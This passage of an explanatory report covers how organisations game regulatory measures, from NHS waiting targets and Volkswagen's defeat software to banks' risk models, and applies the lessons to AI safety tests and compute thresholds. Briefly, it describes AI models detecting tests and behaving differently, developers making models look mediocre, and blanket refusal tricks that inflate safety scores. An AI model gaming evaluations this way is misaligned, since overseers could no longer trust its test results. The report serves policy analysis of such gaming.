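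In a companion paper, Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), they work out how a decision-maker should respond. Suppose a regulator uses a safety score to set the time between inspections, with longer intervals for safer firms. It multiplies the score by a weight, β, and adds a constant. Firms want longer intervals, so

score = true level + m × β × gaming ability,

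where m reflects how easily firms in general can move the score. With m at 1, two firms with a true level of 10 and gaming abilities of 0 and 2 would score 10 and 12 if the weight were 1, but 10 and 11 if it were 0.5.

In Frankel and Kartik's numerical example, firms vary as much in gaming ability as in true level, and the two are unrelated. If the regulator chooses the constant correctly, the average squared error of its decisions is

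(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term is the error from understating real differences between firms, and the second is the error from gaming. A naive regulator would calibrate the rule on old, ungamed scores and so use a weight of 1. Its error would be 1, the same as if it had ignored the scores and treated all firms alike.

If this regulator re-estimated the weight from the new scores, it would get 0.5. Firms would then game less, and the next estimates would be 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73. The weight would settle at about 0.68, where the rule fits the data it produces, with an error of 0.32. But a weight of 0.59 would give a lower error of 0.29.

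The lower weight helps because it discourages gaming, which makes the scores more informative. A weight of 0.68 makes the best use of the scores the regulator already has, so lowering it slightly would add almost no error even if firms didn't respond. Most of the improvement in this example comes from allowing for gaming at all, and going from 0.68 to 0.59 removes only about 9 percent of the remaining error. Frankel and Kartik show that the gain can be much larger when the firms with the lowest true levels are also the best at gaming.

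Keeping the weight at 0.59 is difficult. Firms game less at that weight, so anyone who analyses the resulting scores will find that a weight of 0.74 would fit them better, and the regulator will appear to be underusing good data. If firms expect the regulator to raise the weight, they will go on gaming as before. The regulator therefore has to commit to the lower weight in advance, for instance through a statute that fixes it for several years.

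A regulator that shares a measure with others has less to gain from underusing it. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank that made too little use of credit data would lose out to its competitors, so a competitive market ends up at the equivalent of 0.68. AI regulators in different countries could have a similar problem if they all relied on one public benchmark, because each would control only some of the decisions that depended on the score.

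How far to reduce the weight depends on how much firms differ in gaming ability compared with how much they differ in safety. If the spread in gaming ability is half the spread in safety, the best weight in this model is about 0.77. It falls to 0.59 if the two spreads are equal, and to 0.42 if the spread in gaming ability is twice as large. As in the earlier example, the stakes should be lower when gaming is easier, but the measure is still worth using.

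The advice reverses if the regulator values gaming ability itself. In the example, this happens when gaming ability makes up more than about 38 percent of what the regulator wants to know. An employer might value gaming ability, since someone good at preparing for a test may also be good at preparing for other tasks. A safety regulator would need evidence that firms skilled at raising test scores are also skilled at fixing faults before valuing it in the same way.

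Gaming doesn't always make a measure less informative. If firms with higher true levels of the measured quality can also raise their scores more easily, the scores can still identify every firm's true level. Every score is inflated, but a firm with a low level would need too much effort to imitate one with a high level. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) reports one simulation in which manipulation improved predictions and another in which it raised the squared error of a standard regression from 0.27 to about 3,960.

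### Telling improvement from gaming

The models so far treat every change in a score as fake. In practice some firms will respond to a rule by becoming safer, and this can change where the pass mark should be.

In the earlier example, passing is worth 2 to each firm. If a point of real improvement costs 1.5 and faking a point costs 1, firms fake and the regulator needs a pass mark of 12. If checks raise the cost of faking a point to 2, real improvement becomes the cheaper way to pass. A mark of 12 would then fail firms between 10 and about 10.7, which are already safe enough but would have to spend more than 2 to reach 12. A mark of 10 would pass them and also lead firms between about 8.7 and 10 to improve to 10. The regulator should therefore move the mark back to 10, unless it wants more safety than it first asked for. But firms would bunch at the mark whether they were faking or improving,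 so the regulator can't tell from the scores which they are doing.

*Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) drops the assumption that changing a feature leaves the true outcome unchanged, and separates features that cause the outcome from features that are only correlated with it. To use this distinction, a regulator has to know which features are causal. Miller, Milli and Hardt proved in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) that any procedure for designing rules that encourage improvement must solve a non-trivial causal inference problem.

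Suppose developers with large red teams, groups of staff who attack their own company's models to find faults, have fewer incidents. As with long safety reports, this may only show that careful developers have both, in which case requiring large red teams would add staff without making models safer. The regulator would have to run an experiment, or see what happens when developers enlarge their red teams for reasons unrelated to how careful they are, because more data of the same kind won't settle the question.

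A regulator that knows how each kind of effort affects each measure can sometimes choose a rule that rewards improvement more than gaming. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan study this in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018). In their model, people divide their effort among activities that each affect one or more of the features that determine their score. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends this approach to people who may not fully understand the rule or the effects of their effort.

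A regulator might test models on some published questions and some new ones. An hour of real safety training raises both scores by 1 point, while an hour of memorising answers raises only the published score, by 3. If the published questions count for a share w of the total, training adds 1 point an hour to the total and memorising adds 3w. Developers will prefer training as long as w is less than a third, so the regulator can keep the published questions at a weight of a quarter. But if developers find a trick that raises both scores by 2 an hour, such as making the model refuse anything that sounds technical, no choice of weights will make them prefer real training. The regulator would need a new measure that the trick doesn't improve.

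### How well AI developers fit the assumptions

These models were mostly built with loan applicants, students and websites in mind. Unlike those groups, AI developers are few, rich and better informed than the people who judge them.

A bank can use data on thousands of past borrowers to learn how credit scores relate to repayment. An AI regulator may have only half a dozen leading developers to study, and the severe harms it cares about are rare. It can't reliably estimate how much developers differ in gaming ability, so it can't calculate a weight such as 0.59 and can only judge roughly how much to reduce the measure's weight. Exceptions also matter more in a small industry. A firm that can game the measure with half the usual effort hardly affects the accuracy of a rule for a thousand firms, but it is a sixth of an industry of six and may have the most dangerous model. However, a regulator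 with only six firms can look closely at how each one prepares for its tests, which a bank can't do for every applicant.

Each firm also has more influence over the rule when there are only a few firms. Contestant can respond to Jury's rule but has no say in it, whereas a large AI developer can lobby over the pass mark, the choice of test and the weight on each result. A regulator can't count on keeping a rule in place if the firms it regulates can get it changed.

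Developers' spending on gaming is a problem for any measure with a fixed top score, because the regulator can't raise the pass mark above that score to compensate. Suppose a test is scored out of 100, the regulator wants a true level of 80, a licence is worth $1 billion and each faked point costs $1 million. A developer would be willing to fake up to 1,000 points, so the corrected pass mark would have to be 1,080. The regulator can raise the mark by only 20 points, which is enough only if faking a point costs at least $50 million. Otherwise every firm can reach the top score, and the test no longer distinguishes between them. The regulator would have to make faking more expensive or make less depend on the result, for example by responding to a low score with closer supervision instead of a ban.

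Wealth could also make developers more alike. If they can all afford the same consultants and preparation, their scores may rise by similar amounts and stay in roughly the right order, as long as they don't reach the top of the scale. A regulator should worry more about the ranking when it compares rich developers with poor ones, or a company that has spent years preparing for a test with one that is new to it.

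The assumption that both players know what gaming requires is weaker here, because developers know what is in their training data and which tricks they have tried, and a regulator mostly doesn't. Some evidence suggests that rough knowledge can be enough. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on data about spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, deliberately allowing for mistakes about what gaming requires and how much of it occurs. The method still classified more accurately than a standard one, even when there was only a little gaming. But an outsider has a way to estimate what spammers give up by gaming, since removing a link to harmful software defeats the purpose of the spam. A regulator has no comparable guide to what a developer must do or give up to raise a safety score without making its model safer.

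After a round of safety training, a company may see its model's test score rise without knowing whether the model will behave better in use or has only become better at the test. In that case, asking the company won't settle the question, and both the company and its overseers need evidence from outside the test. The company has less reason to look for that evidence once its model has passed.

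## Gamed measures in health care, schools, banking and car testing

Regulators of hospitals, schools, banks and cars have long dealt with organisations that game their measures. In each field, researchers have compared the gamed figures with other evidence, such as death records or a test nobody had prepared for. Their results show how much good a gamed measure can still do, which can't be worked out from theory alone.

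### Waiting times in English health care

In the early 2000s the English National Health Service (NHS) began giving each of its hospital and ambulance organisations, called trusts, a yearly rating of zero to three stars. The ratings combined about 50 kinds of target into one published score, and managers of badly rated trusts could lose their jobs. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) call this regime "targets and terror" and compare it to Soviet production targets.

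Several of the main targets were time limits. Ambulances had to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and emergency departments had to admit, discharge or transfer nearly all their patients within four hours. For planned hospital treatment, the government set a maximum wait of 18 months in 2001 and lowered it in steps to six months by the end of 2005.

The ambulance target dated from 1996, but in 1999–2000 some trusts still reached only 40 percent of these emergencies in time. In 2002–03 the target began to count heavily towards the star ratings, and by the end of that year even the worst trust reported reaching nearly 70 percent in time.

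Some of these reports were false. When trusts record response times honestly, the number of responses declines fairly smoothly from one minute to the next. Some trusts' records instead had a spike at eight minutes and very few responses just after it. An official inspectorate found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" times to bring them under eight minutes. Trusts also differed in when they started the clock and which calls they counted as life-threatening. These calls made up less than 10 percent of emergency calls at some trusts and more than 50 percent at others. Some trusts allegedly moved depots from the countryside to towns, which raised the overall percentage of calls reached within eight minutes but left rural patients waiting longer.

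The spike is good evidence that trusts altered the records of responses that narrowly missed the target, but it doesn't show how much of the overall rise was false. Faster responses, a later clock start and a different mix of calls would all have raised the same figure.

The eight-minute target stayed in force until 2017. By then, according to NHS England's *New ambulance service standards announced* (2017), dispatchers sometimes sent three or four vehicles to one call to be sure of meeting it, and one vehicle in four turned back before arriving. The new standard for the most serious calls is an average of seven minutes, and the clock stops only when the most appropriate vehicle arrives, rather than the first. An average leaves little incentive to alter the recorded times of near misses, because changing 8 minutes 10 seconds to 7 minutes 50 takes only 20 seconds off one call. But an average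 can hide a few very long waits, so at least nine calls in ten must also get a response within 15 minutes, according to *Ambulance Response Programme*, a page from SECAmb, the ambulance service for south-east England.

NHS England (2017) recommended the change after a trial covering 14 million calls, in which it attributed no patient safety incidents to the new system.

### Emergency departments and the four-hour target

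Official figures for emergency departments also improved quickly, with the share of patients who spent more than four hours there falling from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent in the spring of 2004. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that they had dealt with 96 percent of patients within four hours, but only 77 percent of patients in an independent survey said they had been dealt with in that time. The same survey had found 69 percent two years earlier. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, but if they misjudged it equally in both years, the eight-point rise was real.

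Bevan and Hood list some of the ways hospitals reached the target. Hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the weeks when the government was measuring performance. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of letting them in. To meet a related limit on how long patients could wait for a bed, staff put trolleys in hallways and reclassified them as beds.

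Even so, the four-hour target seems to have saved lives. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, found a very large spike in departures at four hours. They estimated the distribution of waits without the target and concluded that the target had shortened affected patients' waits by 21 minutes on average. Doctors also ordered more tests and admitted more people to hospital. The extra patients received hardly any treatment after admission, so many of them were probably admitted only to meet the target. These admissions raised the government's payments for inpatient care by about 5 percent. Yet deaths within 30 days fell by 14 percent among affected patients.

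Either the shorter waits or the extra admissions could have caused this fall in deaths. Gruber and colleagues used two comparisons to find out which. The target shortened waits by different amounts for patients with more and less severe conditions, but changed their chances of admission about equally. When the wards were crowded, the target had a different effect on admissions but much the same effect on waits. The reduction in deaths varied with severity but not with crowding, so the shorter waits probably caused it.

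This evidence is limited because England has no systematic records of these waits from before the target, and the target applied to every hospital, so there were no hospitals without it to compare. The estimate therefore relies on the assumption that the patients whom staff hurried through were no healthier to begin with than similar patients who waited longer. Gruber and colleagues found little difference in the patients' recorded characteristics, but doctors can see things that are not in the records.

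*The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, an article from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research institute, estimates that the target led to about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13. The cost per year of healthy life was similar to that of other treatments the NHS pays for. If the estimate is right, a regulator who took the spike at four hours as proof that the target had failed, and dropped it, might have let thousands more people die.

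### Planned treatment in England and Scotland

For planned treatment, researchers could compare England with Scotland, which did not adopt the English regime. The two countries had a common health policy until 1999, when the Scottish government took charge of its own health service. Scotland kept some waiting-time targets but did not publish hospitals' results or punish managers who missed the targets. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, subtracted the change in Scottish waits from the change in English waits to estimate the English regime's effect.

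Scotland's published waiting lists were misleading too. They left out patients with certain codes, such as those who had postponed treatment or whose cases were a low priority. In December 2002, 28 percent of the people waiting had such a code. The published lists showed a smaller share of patients waiting more than six months in Scotland than in England, but Scotland's share was larger from March 2000 onwards when the omitted patients were counted.

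Propper and colleagues therefore made the comparison with three sets of data, including hospital discharge records, which neither government used to check whether hospitals had met their targets. All three showed English waits falling relative to Scottish ones. In both the discharge records and the published lists, the share of patients waiting more than six months fell by about 20 percent and the share waiting more than a year fell by about 60 percent. Manipulation of the lists can't explain the whole improvement, because the discharge records show it too.

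A second paper, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), looked for side effects of the targets. Relative to Scotland, the average wait fell by 13 days and the 90th-percentile wait fell by 55 days. Hospitals admitted 11 percent more patients for planned treatment. Emergency admissions did not fall and death rates did not rise, although Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model suggests that hospitals would neglect whatever the targets left out. Patients admitted with heart attacks became less likely to die within 30 days.

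Hospitals gamed the waiting-list target by suspending patients from the list as temporarily unavailable or removing them altogether, so that those patients no longer counted. Propper and colleagues compared English hospitals by the share of their waiting patients who would exceed the limit unless treated within three months. When this share was one percentage point higher, a hospital admitted just under 1 percent more patients, suspended about 2 percent more and removed about 2.7 percent more. Hospitals under more pressure therefore both treated more patients and gamed the target more, as the theory of incentives would predict.

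Some of the gaming did harm that these death rates would not reveal. One major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Bevan and Hood cite a parliamentary committee's finding that 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result, and they think the number is probably too low. Propper and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cover only patients whom hospitals treated, so the measures would miss anyone who came to harm after being taken off a list. They also could not separate the effect of the targets from the effect of the accompanying publicity and penalties.

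The waiting-time targets were nevertheless worth pursuing. The star ratings were less useful for telling good hospitals from bad ones, and one study found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult intensive care. The government also made little effort to check the figures, and nobody audited them systematically. When auditors visited 41 trusts in 2002, they found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. Bevan and Hood call the lack of systematic auditing an "audit hole" and suggest that a suspicious reader might think ministers preferred not to know.

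The government soon abandoned the star ratings but kept tightening the limit on waiting times for planned treatment. By 2008 the limit was 18 weeks, according to *You Don't Always Get What You Want*, an article from OHE, a British health economics institute.

### School tests

In 1996 Chicago's school system raised the stakes of its yearly reading and mathematics tests. Pupils in some grades might have to repeat a year if they scored too low, and the city put schools on probation if too few of their pupils reached the national norm in reading. Teachers whose pupils' results suggested cheating had the chance to erase wrong answers and fill in right ones before handing in the answer sheets.

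Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for two signs that teachers had cheated on tests. One was a class whose scores jumped in one year and fell back the next, since pupils don't usually forget over the summer what they have really learned. The other was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving the same answers to a series of hard questions. Either sign could appear by chance or because of good teaching, so they counted only classes with both. They estimated that serious cheating took place in at least 4 to 5 percent of classrooms each year, and that it became more common when incentives strengthened even slightly. Their method would miss subtler cheating, such as giving pupils extra time.

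In 2002 Chicago let Jacob and Levitt test their method for detecting teachers who cheat. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2003) describes how officials retested more than 100 classes under closer control. Scores fell sharply in the suspected classes, but held up in a random group and in classes that had made large gains without suspicious answers. Because the gains in that last group held up, a regulator that treated every large gain as cheating would have punished some of the city's best teachers.

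Scores can also be inflated in the nineteen out of twenty classrooms where nobody cheats, because teachers can spend more time on the topics and types of question that usually appear in a test, and less on the rest of the subject. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing*, studied a school district that had replaced one commercial test with another. Scores dropped by about half a school year when the new test arrived, then recovered within a few years. When the researchers then gave pupils the old test, scores were about half a school year lower than when teachers had been preparing classes for it. The pupils had become better at whichever test was in use without learning more mathematics overall.

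Finding this kind of inflation requires an *audit measure*, a second measure with little or nothing depending on it. A good example in American schools is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the federal government gives to a sample of pupils. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, and neither pupils nor their schools receive a score, so teachers gain nothing by preparing for it.

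Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, compared scores on NAEP, a national test, with scores on the state test that Texas used to judge its schools. Gains were several times larger on the state test than on NAEP. The gap between white pupils and pupils of colour shrank on the state test, but on NAEP it was large and growing slightly. The state test was therefore unreliable both as a measure of overall progress and as a guide to which pupils needed help.

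A gap between gains on a state test and gains on NAEP is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove gaming. The tests may cover different topics, and a state might have good reasons to give some topics more weight than NAEP does. Pupils also may not try as hard when nothing depends on the result. But if they never try hard on NAEP, their low effort lowers scores every year and largely cancels out when researchers compare gains.

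The No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 raised the stakes of tests throughout the country, but it also required states that took federal money for poor pupils to take part in NAEP every two years. In *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*, Dee and Jacob (2011) used NAEP scores to estimate that the law had raised the mathematics scores of nine- and ten-year-olds by about 0.23 standard deviations by 2007, enough to move an average pupil to about the 59th percentile. They found no improvement in reading. High-stakes tests could still lead to some real learning when teachers were gaming them, but without NAEP nobody could have known how much, or in which subject.

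### Banks' estimates of their own risk

Banks have to fund part of their lending with capital, mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. Bankers generally prefer to hold less capital than regulators want. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets international standards, used to require roughly the same capital for every loan to a company, so banks could earn more by lending to the riskiest companies. In 2004 the Committee agreed on new rules that let large banks calculate their requirements with their own statistical models, so that safer loans would need less capital.

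Under these rules, a bank that estimated a lower risk of default could hold less capital. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2016) compares loans under German banks' own models with loans still under the old rules, which was possible because the banks moved their loans to the new system in stages. Actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the models predicted. The banks held less capital against loans made under the models, even though those loans defaulted more often than loans under the old rules.

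Honest mistakes could have produced some of this, but the banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier than they told the regulator. Interest rates are a useful independent check because a bank that set them as low as its reported risk implied would lose money. In a later version of the study, Behn and colleagues found that banks with more to gain underreported risk more, so a uniform correction wouldn't have fixed the problem.

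The Basel Committee kept the models but added two *backstops*, cruder measures that limit the effect of gaming a finer one. The first is the leverage ratio, which requires top-quality capital worth at least 3 percent of a bank's total exposures, however safe the bank says they are. The second is the output floor, which the Committee agreed in 2017. It stops a bank's models from reducing its risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines its capital requirement, below 72.5 percent of what the Committee's standard formula gives.

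Suppose a bank has lent €100 billion. The standard formula counts all of it, but the bank's own models count only €40 billion. With a minimum requirement of 6 percent, the bank would need €2.4 billion of capital under its own models. The leverage ratio raises this to €3 billion, and the output floor raises it to 6 percent of €72.5 billion, or €4.35 billion. The models can still lower the requirement from €6 billion to €4.35 billion, so a bank with safe loans can hold less capital, but gaming the models further would not reduce the requirement below that.

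Some evidence suggests that the leverage ratio, the cruder measure, would have given a better warning than risk-weighted ratios before the 2008 financial crisis. In *The Dog and the Frisbee*, Haldane and Madouros (2012) looked at about 100 large banks as they stood at the end of 2006. Banks that survived the crisis had clearly higher leverage ratios than banks that failed, but the difference in their risk-weighted ratios was not statistically significant. However, few countries limited leverage at the time, so most of these banks had little reason to game the leverage ratio. It was working as an audit measure, and it may work less well once regulators make it a target.

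Banks have since found ways to game the leverage ratio. In 2018 the Basel Committee complained that some were cutting their exposures just before reporting their leverage at the end of each quarter, then rebuilding them afterwards. It responded by requiring large banks to disclose daily averages for some of these exposures. The leverage ratio can also make risky lending more attractive, since it requires as much capital for a safe government bond as for a loan to a struggling company. Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang (2017), in *The Leverage Ratio, Risk-Taking and Bank Stability*, found that European banks close to the limit did take somewhat more risk, but that their extra capital more than offset it. This is a reason to use a backstop alongside a finer measure rather than in place of it.

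### Car emissions

For decades, regulators measured car emissions in a laboratory, with the car running on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. This made the results easy to compare, but manufacturers also knew exactly what the test would involve.

Volkswagen exploited this with software in its diesel cars. According to a September 2015 notice of violation from the US Environmental Protection Agency, the software used signals such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure to recognise an emissions test. It ran the pollution controls fully during a test but reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. The notice covered about 482,000 cars in the United States, and Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million worldwide had the software.

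Researchers at West Virginia University had found the first evidence by driving cars with measuring equipment on board. Their 2014 report for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, covered three diesel cars. Two were Volkswagens that passed in the laboratory, but on the road one exceeded the emissions limit by 15 to 35 times and the other by 5 to 20 times. The third, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit. The laboratory results had not distinguished the BMW from the Volkswagens, although it was far cleaner on the road.

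Most of the gap between laboratory and road emissions in Europe had less to do with fraud. Manufacturers could lawfully prepare a test car to use as little fuel as possible, for instance by choosing favourable tyres and temperatures. The ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2016) used fuel records from about a million cars to compare real carbon dioxide emissions with official figures, and found that real emissions were about 9 percent higher in 2001 and 42 percent higher in 2015. At those rates, a car with an official figure of 130 grams per kilometre in 2001 and one with a figure of 100 in 2015 would both have emitted about 142 grams on the road, so the official figure would have fallen by 23 percent with no real improvement.

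The European Union responded by requiring new models, from September 2017, to pass a more realistic laboratory test and to keep their nitrogen oxide emissions within a limit on public roads. At first this limit was 2.1 times the laboratory limit, because road conditions vary and portable equipment is less precise. For fuel use, the EU relies on data from cars in service. Since 2021, new cars have had to carry a device that records their fuel consumption, and manufacturers send the readings to the European Commission.

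The Commission's first results, published in 2024, showed that petrol and diesel cars emitted about 20 percent more carbon dioxide than their official figures. Plug-in hybrids, which can run on a battery or on fuel, emitted about three and a half times their official figures, mainly because people charged them less often than the official calculation assumed. An on-road test wouldn't have revealed this, because the tester decides whether to charge the battery. The EU has been lowering the assumed share of electric driving since 2025.

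### What made the difference, and where AI is harder

| Case | What depended on the measure | How hard it was to fake | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| English waiting times | Managers' jobs, public ratings | Easy to alter a record or remove a patient | Patient surveys, discharge records, deaths |
| School tests | Pupils' progress, schools' status | Easy to alter answers or teach to the test | Retests, NAEP |
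| Banks' risk models | How much capital a bank needed | Easy to choose a flattering model | Interest rates at once, defaults years later |
| Car emissions | Permission to sell a model | Software was costly to design but cost almost nothing per car | Road tests, fuel records |

Some measures did more good than others, and one difference between them is how close they were to the goal. Patients want shorter waits, so a hospital that really shortened its waits had already achieved part of the goal. But a higher test score has no value to a pupil who has learned nothing, and a low estimate of a loan's risk doesn't make the borrower more likely to repay. The stakes can't explain the difference in results, because they were high in all four cases. Ease of faking doesn't explain it either, since English hospitals could easily alter their records and still shortened their waits.

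The independent checks mattered because outsiders could carry them out. The West Virginia researchers needed only some cars and portable equipment, not Volkswagen's cooperation. But Germany's banking regulator had to wait for borrowers to default, by which time the banks had already made the loans. In every case, outsiders learned the size of the problem from something the organisation had not been preparing for.

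An AI regulator would find such checks harder to obtain. Deaths in English hospitals and defaults in German banks were common enough to count, but the AI harms that worry regulators most are rare or have never happened, so there may be no equivalent of the 30-day death rate to show whether a gamed safety test had done some good. Outsiders can test a released model, as the researchers tested cars, but not one that a developer uses only internally. A model may also detect a test and behave differently even if no engineer programmed it to, unlike Volkswagen's software, so investigators might not find any code or person responsible.

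Comparisons are also harder with AI. Propper and colleagues could use Scotland as a comparison because patients there were subject to different rules, but AI developers sell the same models in many countries, and one country's rules may change what a developer does everywhere. The units of measurement are also less stable. A minute or a gram of pollution meant the same in 2017 as in 1996, so researchers could compare results over two decades. AI developers can master a test within a year or two of its release, and researchers can't use an audit measure that goes out of date that quickly to tell whether safety has improved over a longer period.

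## Computing power as a regulatory threshold

A regulator has to decide which AI models to examine before it has any test results for them. The European Union, California and New York all make this selection by training compute. They do so because of *scaling laws*, the regularity that a model's performance improves predictably as its developer uses more computation, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, treat scaling laws as the foundation of every compute threshold, so anything that weakens the link between compute and performance also weakens the threshold.

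### Why regulators count operations

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) describes compute as detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Large training runs need buildings full of chips and a lot of electricity, governments can restrict who buys the chips, and anyone with the right records can count the operations. Data and algorithms are much harder to track.

A developer can also estimate a model's training compute before training starts, because it has to reserve its chips in advance, whereas a test score exists only once there is a model to test. EU law takes advantage of this by requiring a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, even if training is still under way.

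The estimate takes little more than multiplication. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer two methods. One starts from the hardware:

operations = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved.

At half its peak speed, an Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 10,000 of them would take about 23 days to reach 10²⁵. The other method starts from the model. For many large language models,

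operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where a token is a word or part of a word. A model with 100 billion parameters and 16.7 trillion training tokens comes to about 10²⁵.

A false figure for computing power is harder to sustain than an inflated test score, because it can be checked against chips, electricity bills and invoices. A developer that used 3 × 10²⁵ operations and reported 9 × 10²⁴ would, if asked, have to explain what its chips were doing the rest of the time. But Ansari points out that governments have so far relied on the figures developers report, without any independent technical check. The EU guidelines also accept an estimate if, in the developer's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30 percent. A model reported at 8 × 10²⁴ operations could therefore have taken 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

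### The thresholds now in law

| Law | Compute threshold | Other test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ (a guide only) | Model generates language, or makes images or video from text | Documentation, copyright policy |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ (developer can contest) | Commission can also designate a model | Risk assessment, incident reports, cybersecurity |
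| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Reports on models and incidents; published safety frameworks from large developers |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million | Safety frameworks, incident reports |

The AI Act presumes that a model above the 10²⁵ threshold has "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This presumption is *rebuttable*, so the developer can argue that its model falls short, for instance by submitting benchmark results, but its duties continue while the Commission decides. The developer can't escape the duties by arguing that its safeguards make the model safe, since the duties include having safeguards. Whether the duties apply can therefore still depend on test scores, which gives developers a reason to make their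 models look mediocre.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. According to the AI Act Service Desk, which answers questions about the law for the Commission, a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive.

The EU still sets the threshold at 10²⁵, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which incorporates the amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026. Neither that page nor the Service Desk's published answers name any model that the Commission has designated on other grounds.

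Pressure to change the threshold has come mostly from governments that want it to cover fewer companies. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the following months.

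California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, uses a threshold ten times higher and also separates developers by revenue. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer" and has to report serious incidents. Only a "large frontier developer", with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, also has to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A company with a model at 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and revenue of $450 million therefore has to report incidents but doesn't have to publish a framework. New York amended its RAISE Act before the law took effect, bringing it closer to California's.

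### What goes into the total

Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ operations for *pre-training*, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. It uses another 1.5 × 10²⁴ to generate *synthetic data*, which is training material written by a model, and 1 × 10²⁴ for *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from how well it did. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁵, just above the EU threshold of 10²⁵. Leaving out either the synthetic data or the reinforcement learning would put the total below the threshold.

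In the EU all three would normally count, because the European Commission asks developers to include any computation that contributes to a model's capabilities before release. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the computation used to generate all 100. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and research that only taught its staff something. It can also leave out the training of a separate reward model, the automatic grader often used in reinforcement learning.

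One exemption makes it easy to get under the threshold. Developers don't have to count the computation used to generate synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. The developer in the example could therefore reduce its total to 9 × 10²⁴ by publishing its synthetic data, without changing the model. This would give its competitors useful data, which may deter some companies, but a company that already shares its data would lose nothing.

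Whether a model crosses a compute threshold depends on which operations the law counts. California's SB 1047, an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered *fine-tuning*, a shorter round of training on more specialised data, but apparently only when the starting model was already above 10²⁶ operations. A developer could have trained a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, fine-tuned it with another 5 × 10²⁵ and stayed outside the bill's scope with a total of 1.4 × 10²⁶. SB 53 closes this gap by counting fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications along with the original training run, but it doesn't mention synthetic data.

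Pistillo and Villalobos think that counting every bit of fine-tuning would be a mistake. Most fine-tuning takes less than 1 percent of the computation used in pre-training, and tens of thousands of modified versions of a single popular family of models are already in circulation. They suggest counting it only when it exceeds 15 percent of the original training, alone or in total. This figure comes from a scaling law in which a model's error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.15. To reduce the error by 2 percent, about the smallest improvement that stands out from the noise, a developer needs

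0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times as much compute, or 14.4 percent more.

The calculation is reasonable for general ability, but less so for dangerous capabilities. In one case that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, further training with less than 10 percent of the original compute greatly improved a model's mathematical ability. They also acknowledge a method that drastically improved performance on practical tasks with 0.1 to 1 percent. A developer that wanted a model to be good at one dangerous task could stay far below 15 percent. The exemption would also create another limit to exploit, since a model pre-trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations could receive 1.3 × 10²⁴ more and reach 1.03 × 10²⁵ without being counted as crossing the EU's threshold.

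### When another company modifies the model

In the EU, all later work by the original developer counts towards the same model, whatever name the developer sells it under. When a different company modifies a model, the Commission gives that company the duties of a provider (the Act's term for whoever develops a model and puts it on the market) if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original posed systemic risk, so does the modified version.

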